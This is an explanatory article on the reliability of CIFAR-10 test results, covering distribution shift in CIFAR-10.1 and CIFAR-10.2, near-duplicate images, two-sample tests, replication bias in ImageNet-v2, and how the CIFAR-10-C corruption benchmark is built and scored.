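They ran an automatic search for good CIFAR-10 network designs, in which earlier results guide later choices, and compared 20 designs picked at random from it. The networks' average accuracy was 96.8%. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 93.8% if their mistakes were independent.

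Similarity protects a test set because a classifier gets an inflated score when the test images happen to suit it. If a second classifier gives nearly the same answers, the same images suit both, so testing the second adds little chance of a new fluke. Mania and colleagues turn this into a bound. For $k$ classifiers chosen independently of the test set, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no estimated accuracy is wrong by more than the larger of these two terms:

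$$\sqrt{2\log(4N_\eta/\delta)/n} \quad\text{and}\quad 4\sqrt{2(1-\eta)\log(4k/\delta)/n}$$

Here $N_\eta$ is the number of representatives needed for every classifier to have similarity of at least $\eta$ to one slightly better and one slightly worse representative. The bound holds as long as $\eta$ is not too close to 1. When the classifiers are very similar, $N_\eta$ is far smaller than $k$ and $1-\eta$ is small, so both terms shrink.

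For the 20 random designs, a sharper version of this calculation allows 9.9 times as many tests as the standard guarantee. The multiple rises to about 16,000 under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every classifier and mistakes on the rest are independent. Mania and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold exactly for ImageNet classifiers, so the smaller figure is safer. They do not explain why the classifiers are so similar.

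Other explanations probably apply less to CIFAR-10 or are harder to check. Many classes make a test set harder to exploit, but CIFAR-10 has only ten. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A short description can hold little information about the quirks of the 10,000 test images.

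### Near-duplicates in the original test set

Some of the drop comes from an advantage that classifiers had on the old test set. Recht and colleagues found that most classifiers correctly label 99% to 100% of the 800 or so test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set. The team worked out how much this inflates a clean accuracy of 93%. If $a$ is the accuracy on the other 92% of the images,

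$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00, \qquad a = \frac{0.85}{0.92} \approx 0.924$$

Without the near-duplicates, the classifier would score 92.4%, a loss of 0.6 points. VGG and ResNet models with similar accuracy lose 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1. The same calculation gives a loss of less than 0.2 points for the AutoAugment network.

Barz and Denzler report a much lower figure in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, 3.3% of the test set. That includes 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, so only the 286 should be compared with Recht and colleagues' 800. The two papers also define duplicates differently. Barz and Denzler call two images near-duplicates only if they come from the same camera shot, with changes such as a colour shift or a different scale. Their total also includes a separate category for different pictures that a viewer can tell apart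 only at second glance. Recht and colleagues require only the same object in the same pose, which admits separate shots that a viewer could easily tell apart.

Barz and Denzler examined one nearest neighbour per test image, starting with the closest pairs, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were clearly different. Recht and colleagues searched more thoroughly, checking ten neighbours per image under each of their two measures, and used a looser rule. Both differences would raise their count.

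Barz and Denzler also tested six networks on both the original test set and ciFAIR-10, their version with the duplicates replaced. The error rate was on average 0.41 percentage points higher on ciFAIR-10. For ResNet-110 it rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, and for a Wide ResNet from 3.89% to 4.25%. Only two of the six networks changed places in the ranking.

These increases are small, but larger than removing the duplicates alone would produce. ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images that had duplicates in the training set, so its 51 additional errors must come almost entirely from the roughly 325 replacement pictures. That implies an error rate of about 16% on the replacements, compared with 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1. For the Wide ResNet, the rates are about 11% and 10.3%. The estimates for the replacements could be off by several points because there are so few of them. Barz and Denzler chose them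 from the same leftover pictures and under the same written instructions as the two people who selected CIFAR-10.1, so the similar error rates suggest that CIFAR-10.1's difficulty is not just a quirk of those two people's choices.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop in accuracy, because the held-out parts in the cross-validation test were also absent from training, and accuracy did not fall on them. Those images were among the ones the students selected in 2009, whereas CIFAR-10.1 and the replacement pictures came from the images left over.

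This supports Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis that the distribution gap is the main cause. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) provides separate evidence that the two distributions differ. A neural network converted each image into a list of numbers, and a statistical test compared random samples of 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images with samples of 8,500 original test images. The test found a clear shift, although networks that Recht and colleagues had trained to tell the two sets apart did barely better than guessing.

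Even a careful replication can change the distribution by accident. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 points on Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that correcting for a statistical bias in how the team had matched the new images to the old ones left only 3.6 of those points unexplained. CIFAR-10.1 did not use that matching procedure, so the correction does not apply to it.

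## Are the new photographs harder, or only different?

New photographs may lower accuracy because they are harder for any classifier, whatever it trained on, or only because they differ from the images in CIFAR-10, which would affect only classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the evidence favours a mixture of the two. Classifiers that never trained on CIFAR-10 also lose accuracy on the new photographs, but less than classifiers that did.

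A little algebra helps in reading the experiments. Let $h$ be the accuracy lost because the new photographs are harder, and $m$ the accuracy lost because of a mismatch between training and test images. If the two losses simply add up, the drop from the old photographs to the new ones depends on the training images:

| Training images | Drop from old to new photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $h + m$ |
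| Neither set | $h$ |
| The new set | $h - m$ |

In the last row, the old photographs are easier but less familiar to the classifier, so it could do better on either set. Real losses vary between classifiers and may not add up exactly.

### How people do on the hardest images

People have not trained on either set, so testing them is one way to look for $h$. Recht and colleagues first looked at the CIFAR-10.1 photographs that most classifiers got wrong, and found them all valid and recognisable. Because they had picked the photographs themselves, they also ran a small blind experiment on other people.

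Recht and colleagues recruited nine graduate students from three research groups at the University of California, Berkeley, to label each image with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The images from the two sets appeared in random order, so the students could not tell which set an image came from. The researchers used only the hardest 5% or so of each set, ranked by how many classifiers had labelled each image correctly. Including ties, this came to 500 old images and 115 new ones.

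The students averaged 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new, so the new images are no harder for people than the old. Both sets are hard for people too, since the students disagreed with the official label on more than a fifth of the images.

Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary. All nine students labelled the same 115 new images, so adding students would not reduce the chance error from the choice of images. With 115 images, the margin of error for an accuracy of 78% is about 7.6 percentage points.

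The other limit is that the students labelled only the extremes, 115 images that make up 5.7% of CIFAR-10.1. ResNet-110 mislabels 14.8% of the set, so at least nine of those 14.8 points must come from images the students never labelled. If the new set has fewer very clear pictures and more slightly awkward ones, this experiment would not detect the change. That change could make the set harder for networks but not for people, who might label both kinds almost perfectly.

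### Telling the two sets apart

Another approach is to test whether a program can identify which set an image came from. This can show whether the selection of photographs changed at all, but it cannot separate $h$ from $m$, because a set with more awkward poses would be both harder and different.

Recht and colleagues trained networks, called discriminators, to tell which of the two test sets an image came from. They used 1,600 images from each set for training and 400 from each for testing, with the classes balanced. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. A ResNet-32 and a ResNet-110 trained from random weights scored 50.1% and 50.3%, and versions that had first learned to classify CIFAR-10 scored 52.9% and 53.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 49.6% to 56.6%, which includes 50%, so that result could be due to chance.

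Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, reached a different answer with a more sensitive method. A two-sample test asks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Theirs uses a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two images are. If $X$ and $X'$ are random CIFAR-10 images and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random CIFAR-10.1 images, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

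$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

If both sets come from one distribution, two images from different sets are on average as similar as two images from the same set, and the MMD is zero. To check whether a measured MMD could be due to chance, the test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time. It rejects the hypothesis of a single distribution if the measured value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

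The test's result depends heavily on the choice of kernel. Comparing raw pixels misses most of what distinguishes one photograph from another, so Liu and colleagues used a deep kernel, which compares features extracted by a neural network. They trained it on 1,000 images from each set to make the MMD large relative to its random variation, then ran the test on about 1,000 other images from each. The test rejected the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution in 74.4% of repeated trials. If the hypothesis were true, it should be rejected in about 5%.

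They also tried a test based on a discriminator's accuracy, which is in effect what Recht and colleagues had done. It rejected only 45.2% of the time. Accuracy counts a borderline guess as much as an obvious case, which makes the result noisier. Comparing the discriminator's average scores on the two sets, which reflect its confidence, raised the rate to 52.9%.

The two results are therefore compatible. An accuracy test with about 1,000 test images per set fails to detect the difference more than half the time, and Recht and colleagues had 400 per set. If their best discriminator had also scored 53.1% on 1,000 images per set, its confidence interval would have been about 50.9% to 55.3%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

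*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tried the comparison with much less data. Its method first learns kernels on practice problems built from CIFAR-10's labelled training images. To compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, it then only has to weight these kernels, which takes far fewer images than training a network. The table gives the share of trials in which each test detected a difference between the two datasets.

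| Test | 2020: 1,000 training images per set, about 1,000 test images | 2021: 200 training images per set, 900 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator accuracy | 45.2% | 5.7% |
| Discriminator average score | 52.9% | 6.7% |
| MMD, simple kernel on pixels | 31.6% | 31.9% |
| MMD, deep kernel | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| MMD, weighted kernels from practice problems | not tested | 99.3% |

With 200 training images, the discriminators do no better than the 5% expected by chance, while the last method almost never fails. A discriminator accuracy near 50% is therefore poor evidence that two sets match.

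The 2021 paper also compared CIFAR-10.1 with CIFAR-100, which has different classes. With the same number of images, the deep kernel test distinguished CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-100 97.5% of the time and from CIFAR-10 44.4% of the time. CIFAR-10.1 is much closer to CIFAR-10 than to CIFAR-100.

It may seem odd that a difference this subtle could cost a ResNet eight points. But the drop itself implies only a weak discriminator. If $d$ is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, which caps the change in accuracy, the best possible discriminator has accuracy

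$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$$

ResNet-110's drop of 8.3 points means that $d$ must be at least 0.083, so an ideal discriminator that sees both images and labels could score as low as 54.2%. For the random-features classifier's 12.5-point drop, the minimum score is still only 56.3%. Both scores lie inside the confidence interval that Recht and colleagues found for their best discriminator.

### Training on some of the new images

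If unfamiliarity were the main problem, training a network on some of the new photographs should help. Recht and colleagues retrained a VGG network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus half of CIFAR-10.1, about 1,000 images balanced across the classes. They then tested it on the other half. They did this twice, with different random halves.

The network scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. These gains of 0.2 and 0.5 points are well within the margin of error, which is about 2.2 points for 1,000 test images. The network had roughly eight points to recover, so the result seems to support the view that the new photographs are harder.

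The experiment is weak evidence, though, because the new photographs made up only 2% of the training images, and a network can fit them without changing much of what it learned from the rest. Recht and colleagues leave open whether the shift is small or the network cannot learn the new distribution from this training. The experiment does show that training on a small sample of the new photographs does not restore the lost accuracy.

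CIFAR-10.2 allows a stronger version, because its 10,000 training images are enough to train a network on the new photographs alone. That network's drop in accuracy from the CIFAR-10 test set to the CIFAR-10.2 test set measures $h - m$. A fair comparison needs a second network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, because networks with less training data have lower accuracy and tend to show larger drops. The second network's drop measures $h + m$, so half the sum of the two drops estimates $h$, and half their difference estimates $m$.

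Miller and colleagues found that accuracy drops on the new photographs both because they are harder and because they are different. They cite *Harder or Different?*, by Lu, Nott and their co-authors, as consistent with this finding.

### Classifiers that never trained on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues reached that finding with zero-shot prediction, which means using a pretrained model on a task it was not trained for. Their models had been trained on ImageNet, whose classes cover those of CIFAR-10. They enlarged the small CIFAR pictures, fed them to the models and allowed only answers that correspond to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The models were no more fitted to the old photographs than to the new ones, so their drop should be close to $h$.

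Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 against clean accuracy, because comparing raw drops would be misleading when less accurate classifiers generally lose more. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 fall along one trend, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. The zero-shot ImageNet models form a separate trend, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Tests on CIFAR-10.1 led to similar conclusions.

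The remaining gap suggests that the new photographs are harder for current networks. Its smaller size suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes an additional loss of accuracy, and near-duplicates in the original test set account for less than one point of that loss. Consistent with this, the advantage disappeared when Miller and colleagues trained ImageNet models further on CIFAR-10.

The results for CLIP complicate this division. Miller and colleagues built classifiers from two CLIP models using written descriptions of the ten classes, so these models had not trained on CIFAR-10 for the task either. But they were only slightly above the ordinary trend and below the zero-shot ImageNet models. If avoiding CIFAR-10 were enough to remove $m$, they should have been about as close to the diagonal as the ImageNet models.

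So the share of the drop that counts as "harder" depends on the model used to measure it. Models trained on ImageNet are also a biased measure of difficulty, because ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, was built by keeping photographs that people could readily identify, and because enlarged pictures of 32 by 32 pixels look unlike anything in its training set. The zero-shot test is the best evidence here that the new photographs are both harder and different, but it does not reliably show how much of the drop each causes.

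### Wrong labels and ambiguous pictures

If the new sets contained more mislabelled pictures than CIFAR-10, every good classifier, including zero-shot models, would lose accuracy on them. Part of $h$ would then be due to wrong labels.

*Deephys* bases its claim that CIFAR-10.2 has many such pictures on a fairly casual inspection. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and looked at pictures from both sets that involved confusion between airplanes and dogs. They thought other pairs of classes looked similar, but gave no count.

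Searching for strange or mislabelled pictures among a network's apparent mistakes makes such pictures seem more common than they are. A network that recognises objects well will disagree with almost every wrong label, so wrong labels are overrepresented among its apparent mistakes. Airplanes and dogs also look so different that a confusion between them is likely to involve a strange picture or a wrong label.

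Label errors alone could explain the paper's drop of about 10 points only if about 200 of the 2,000 test images were mislabelled, beyond the number expected at CIFAR-10's error rate. People could check this by labelling random samples from both sets without seeing the official labels or the network's predictions.

For CIFAR-10.1, the experiment with the nine students gives a rough upper limit on the number of wrong labels. Most classifiers would be marked wrong on a mislabelled image, so nearly all such images should be among the hardest 115. The students disagreed with the official label on about 22% of those, or 25 images. Even if the official label were wrong in every one of these cases, wrong labels would affect only about 1.2% of CIFAR-10.1 and could explain little of an eight-point drop. This limit does not apply to CIFAR-10.2, which had different annotators and needed six times as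 many pictures.

Ambiguous pictures are harder to deal with because they may have no correct label to restore. An animal that fills twelve pixels could be a deer or a horse, and the label records what one annotator thought, perhaps with help from the keyword. Removing all such pictures would make the test cleaner but also easier. CIFAR-10's makers and the people who replicated it each had to judge by eye which pictures were too ambiguous to keep.

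### How selection can make a replication harder

Recht and colleagues measured how much that line matters on ImageNet. They showed each candidate photograph to at least ten paid online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it belonged to its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool and removed incorrect images by hand.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original ImageNet test |
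|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected photographs | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels and come from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. The first set became the standard replication, called ImageNet-v2, because it seemed the closest match to the original.

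*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* showed that the match was worse than it looked. With only about ten workers per photograph, the measured frequency can be well above or below the true one. If a candidate photograph scores 75%, its true frequency is probably lower, because most photographs in the raw pool are less clear than that. An ImageNet photograph with the same score has already passed a strict selection, so its true frequency is more likely to be above 75%. Pairing the two therefore tends to put a less clear photograph in the new set.

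The paper gives a simple model of the effect. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a distribution $p_1$ in ImageNet and $p_{\text{pool}}$ in the raw pool, and $n$ workers judge each photograph. For a convenient family of distributions with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the true frequencies in the replication follow

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}$$

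With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, only 71% of the replication resembles ImageNet, and the other 29% resembles the raw pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%. It approaches 100% as the number of workers $n$ grows but never reaches it.

To measure the effect, the team collected new judgements from 40 workers per photograph. ImageNet-v2 had appeared slightly clearer than ImageNet in the original measurements, at 73% against 71%, but was less clear in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. The original measurements could not have revealed this because the same scores were used to select the photographs and to check them, so a photograph selected because of a luckily high score also looked clear when checked. After the team corrected for this bias, the unexplained part of the ImageNet-v2 accuracy drop fell from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 points.

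These figures apply only to ImageNet. CIFAR-10.1 was built without matching selection frequencies, so we can't assume that two-thirds of its drop is also a statistical artefact.

The people who picked the images could still have introduced a similar effect. Author A's judgement of whether a picture was clear enough was also imperfect. If the students' first pick left a weaker pool, the pictures that Author A accepted by the same standard would be weaker on average, because more of the borderline ones would pass by luck. The effect was probably largest for keywords such as "alley cat", where good pictures ran short.

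Researchers could measure the effect using the ImageNet method. They would mix random images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, hide where each came from, and ask several dozen people whether each image clearly shows its class. Unlike the experiment with the nine students, this would cover ordinary images as well as the hardest ones. If the new images received fewer yes votes, the researchers could compare classifiers on old and new images with equal shares of yes votes, using one group of voters to match the images and another to check the matches.

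## How is CIFAR-10-C made and scored?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C by applying 19 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Researchers usually score a classifier by its average error rate or accuracy over 15 of the 19 distortions. Networks trained in the ordinary way in 2019 mislabelled about 5% of the clean photographs and 27% to 31% of the distorted ones.

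### The corruptions

The 15 main corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a varied set, so that a better score would reflect greater robustness in general. They also made one extra corruption per group, which researchers can use to choose a model's settings before the final test. The table describes all 19, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The corruption strengths come from YAMLE, a machine learning toolkit whose code for CIFAR-sized images is adapted from the official programs.

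| Group | Corruption | What it does to the picture | Severity 1 → severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Adds a random number to every colour value | Standard deviation 0.04 → 0.10 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Replaces each value with a random count of light particles | 500 → 50 particles at full brightness |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Sets random colour values to the minimum or maximum | 1% → 7% of values |
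| Blur | Defocus blur | Averages each pixel with those in a small disk around it | Radius 0.3 → 1.5 pixels |
| Blur | Glass blur | Blurs slightly and swaps neighbouring pixels at random | One → two rounds of swaps |
| Blur | Motion blur | Smears the picture along a line | Spread 1 → 2.5 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself | Up to 5% → 25% enlargement |
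| Weather | Snow | Whitens the picture and adds streaked flecks | Several settings |
| Weather | Frost | Mixes in part of a photograph of frost | Frost weight 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Weather | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern | Cloud strength 0.2 → 1.5 |
| Weather | Brightness | Makes every pixel lighter | +0.05 → +0.30 |
| Digital | Contrast | Pulls colour values towards the picture's average | Keeps 75% → 15% of the difference |
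| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretches and shifts small regions | Several settings |
| Digital | Pixelation | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again | 30 → 20 pixels wide |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Saves the picture in a lossy format | Quality 80 → 40 |
| Extra: noise | Speckle noise | Adds noise that is stronger in bright areas | 6% → 20% of the value |
| Extra: blur | Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours, nearer ones counting more | Spread 0.4 → 1 pixel |
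| Extra: weather | Spatter | Covers parts of the picture with drops | Water → mud |
| Extra: digital | Saturate | Makes colours weaker or stronger | Weaker → stronger |

Each severity is a preset, and the five presets do not always progress steadily. For example, the saturate corruption reduces colour saturation at severities 1 and 2 but increases it from severity 3 upwards.

The presets are much weaker than those in ImageNet-C, the main benchmark, which distorts larger photographs. Defocus blur in ImageNet-C has a radius of up to 10 pixels. In a CIFAR picture, that blur would spread each pixel over a disk nearly two-thirds as wide as the picture, leaving little of the object visible.

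*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early draft of the benchmark paper, reported that results on 32 by 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. Trying out an idea on CIFAR-10-C's small images takes little compute, but a method that does well on them still needs a test on larger images.

### Gaussian noise at five severities

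Gaussian noise imitates the grain in photographs taken in poor light. The program scales the picture to values between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each value and cuts off anything outside the range. *ConwayNet* (2026) writes the step as

$$\tilde{x}_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, c^2)$$

where $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel and $c$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which sets its strength.

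We can check these strengths against the published pictures. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, compared 500 clean CIFAR-10 images with their distorted versions in the released files. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower when the pixels have changed more:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared change}}$$

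Noise with standard deviation $c$ has a mean squared change of $c^2$, so the PSNR should be about $-20\log_{10} c$.

| Severity | $c$ in CIFAR-10-C | 95% of values change by less than (scale 0–255) | Expected PSNR | Measured PSNR | $c$ in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 20 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 30 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 40 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 45 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 0.26 |
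| 5 | 0.10 | 50 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 0.38 |

The measured values are within 0.3 decibels of those expected from the code. They are slightly higher because cutting off out-of-range values removes some of the noise.

The severity levels are unevenly spaced. The noise grows by half from severity 1 to 2, but only by a ninth from 4 to 5. Motion blur is practically the same at severities 3 and 4. The code uses the same spread for both and only lengthens the tails of the smear at 4, and Zhang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.7 for both. Error plotted against severity can therefore level off because the distortion has stopped growing, even if the classifier is no more robust to it.

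The same severity level changes images by different amounts depending on the corruption. At severity 5, Zhang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 27.6 for JPEG compression and 15.1 for fog. They conclude that severities are comparable within one type of corruption but do not indicate equal difficulty across types.

The last column of the table matters to anyone who generates the noise instead of downloading it, because the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is as strong as severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C. *ConwayNet* uses the ImageNet-C strengths and extends them to 1.20. On CIFAR-10 photographs, that would be a far harder test than CIFAR-10-C, even though both would be called Gaussian noise.

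### The files

The download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes a simple layout. Each corruption has its own file, in which the first 10,000 images are the test photographs at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same photographs at severity 5. A single label file serves all the corruptions. Counting from zero, photograph $i$ at severity $s$ is at position

$$10{,}000\,(s-1) + i$$

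A program that reads only the first 10,000 images of a file will therefore test the mildest severity and give a flattering result.

All 950,000 images are for testing, according to rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C*, and the 15 main corruptions account for 750,000 of them. At one byte per colour value, the full set takes up 950,000 × 3,072 bytes, or 2.9 gigabytes. The download is the same size, so the files evidently store the pixel values uncompressed. ImageNet-C instead uses lightly compressed JPEGs, so its noisy images also contain a little compression damage.

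Many of the programs use random numbers, so running the code again produces slightly different pictures. Each fog cloud is different, motion blur runs in a random direction, and frost uses a random part of a photograph. The official instructions, copied in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend testing on the saved ImageNet-C images instead of generating corruptions during the test, so that every classifier is tested on the same images. The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10-C. The adapted code is another reason for caution, because YAMLE replaced the original motion blur program to avoid depending on a particular software library.

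### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over the corruptions, whereas adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure. It is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever change $\delta$ an attacker makes within a size limit $b$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p \leq b\right)$$

The direction of the changes to an image matters more than their size. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, includes experiments with attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Gaussian noise at severity 1 changes a value by about 0.032 on average, but it moves each value up or down at random, while an attacker chooses all the changes together to cause an error. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore no evidence that a classifier will withstand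 an attack, and RobustBench ranks the two kinds of robustness separately.

The average also depends on how much each corruption counts. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, the weights should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but the benchmark weights all 15 corruptions equally, and all five severities equally. Noise therefore makes up a fifth of the score, and frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, which is far more common in practice. The classifier with the best average may not be the best choice for a camera used mostly in fog.

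### Corruption error and its variants

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary is the plain average over the 15 corruptions and five severities:

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f$$

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. They divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE). If $A_c^f$ is the average error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ over the five severities, then

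$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{A_c^f}{A_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet, the baseline, scores 100%, and a classifier with half as many errors on every corruption scores 50%. Any classifier could serve as the baseline. If the baseline were always wrong, the mCE would equal the plain average of the error rates.

The choice between the two averages can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and the baseline's error is 80% on one and 20% on the other.

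| | Hard corruption | Easy corruption | Plain average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Model A | 40% | 20% | **30%** | 75% |
| Model B | 56% | 10% | 33% | **60%** |

Model A has the lower plain average error because it avoids many errors on the hard corruption. But it only matches the baseline on the easy corruption, where model B makes half as many errors. Dividing by the baseline's error makes a percentage point on the easy corruption count four times as much as one on the hard corruption, so model B gets the better score.

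The plain average is the chance of an error on a photograph, corruption and severity picked at random. The normalised average stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but its weights depend on how well one old network, AlexNet, handles each corruption. If AlexNet were unusually good at handling one of them, every later classifier would look worse on it.

Neither average separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, since a classifier that makes fewer errors on clean pictures will tend to make fewer on distorted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors added by the corruption. With $E_{\text{clean}}^f$ for the error rate on the undistorted pictures, it is

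$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Suppose model A has an error rate of 5% on clean pictures and 25% on corrupted ones, while model B has 12% and 28%. Model A makes fewer errors on both, but model B has the better relative score because corruption adds 16 points to its error rate and 20 to model A's. If corruption raised the baseline's error rate by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, the relative corruption errors would be 50% for model A and 40% for model B.

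Model A is still the better choice for someone who needs correct labels on distorted pictures. The relative score is more useful for studying why classifiers fail, and it is misleading without the clean error. A program that guessed at random among the ten classes would get a perfect relative score of zero, because it would be wrong 90% of the time with or without fog.

On ImageNet-C, several years of progress in image classifiers improved mCE but not relative mCE. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but its clean error rate was much lower, and corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent gain in corruption robustness came from better accuracy in general.

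### Which score papers report

CIFAR-10-C papers usually report the plain average error. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a training method, does this for CIFAR-10-C but still divides by AlexNet's errors for ImageNet-C. Its formula for the unnormalised error on one corruption adds up the errors at the five severities without dividing by five, but the reported figures are clearly averages, since all are below 100%.

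Some papers report accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the plain average error. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities, and its chart of accuracy by severity averages all 19 corruptions, including the four meant for validation. An average over 19 corruptions is not directly comparable with one over 15, and it is a less independent test if the researchers used the extra four to choose their settings.

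Other papers use only the strongest distortions. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests only at severity 5, following earlier work on updating classifiers during the test. The same network scores much worse at this severity than on average across all five. Before comparing two published numbers, readers should check how many corruptions and which severities each paper used, and whether it divided the result by a baseline.

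Even the right average can hide uneven performance across corruptions. The official instructions in ecosyste.ms advise looking at all 15 corruptions separately, because some methods help with certain corruptions and hurt with others, and some are exceptional only against noise.

### How ordinary networks did

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested four network designs after standard training, which altered the training pictures only with random crops and left-right flips. The All Convolutional Network uses convolutional filters for almost every operation. In a DenseNet, layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. A ResNeXt is a ResNet with parallel branches.

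| Network | Clean error | Average error on CIFAR-10-C | Increase, points | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 6.1% | 30.8% | 24.7 | 5.0× |
| DenseNet | 5.8% | 30.7% | 24.9 | 5.3× |
| Wide ResNet | 5.2% | 26.9% | 21.7 | 5.2× |
| ResNeXt | 4.3% | 27.5% | 23.2 | 6.4× |

These results date from 2019, and special training has since lowered the error considerably. The corruptions reduced accuracy much more than new photographs did. These networks lost 22 to 25 points on CIFAR-10-C, while ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points on CIFAR-10.1. ResNeXt made the fewest errors on clean pictures, but the Wide ResNet did slightly better on corrupted ones.

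The average covers a wide range of conditions. *NC-TTT* (Osowiechi and Vargas-Hakim, 2024) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell as severity rose for every method it compared, though all of these methods adapt the classifier during the test.

Noise is probably the most damaging group of corruptions for ordinary networks because it disturbs fine detail. Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, one pattern at a time, and measured a Wide ResNet's errors. Broad waves did little harm, but with fine waves, which alternate over a few pixels, the error rate exceeded 80%. Gaussian noise contains patterns of every width, including the finest, whereas brightness changes the whole picture evenly and fog adds mostly broad, smooth shapes.

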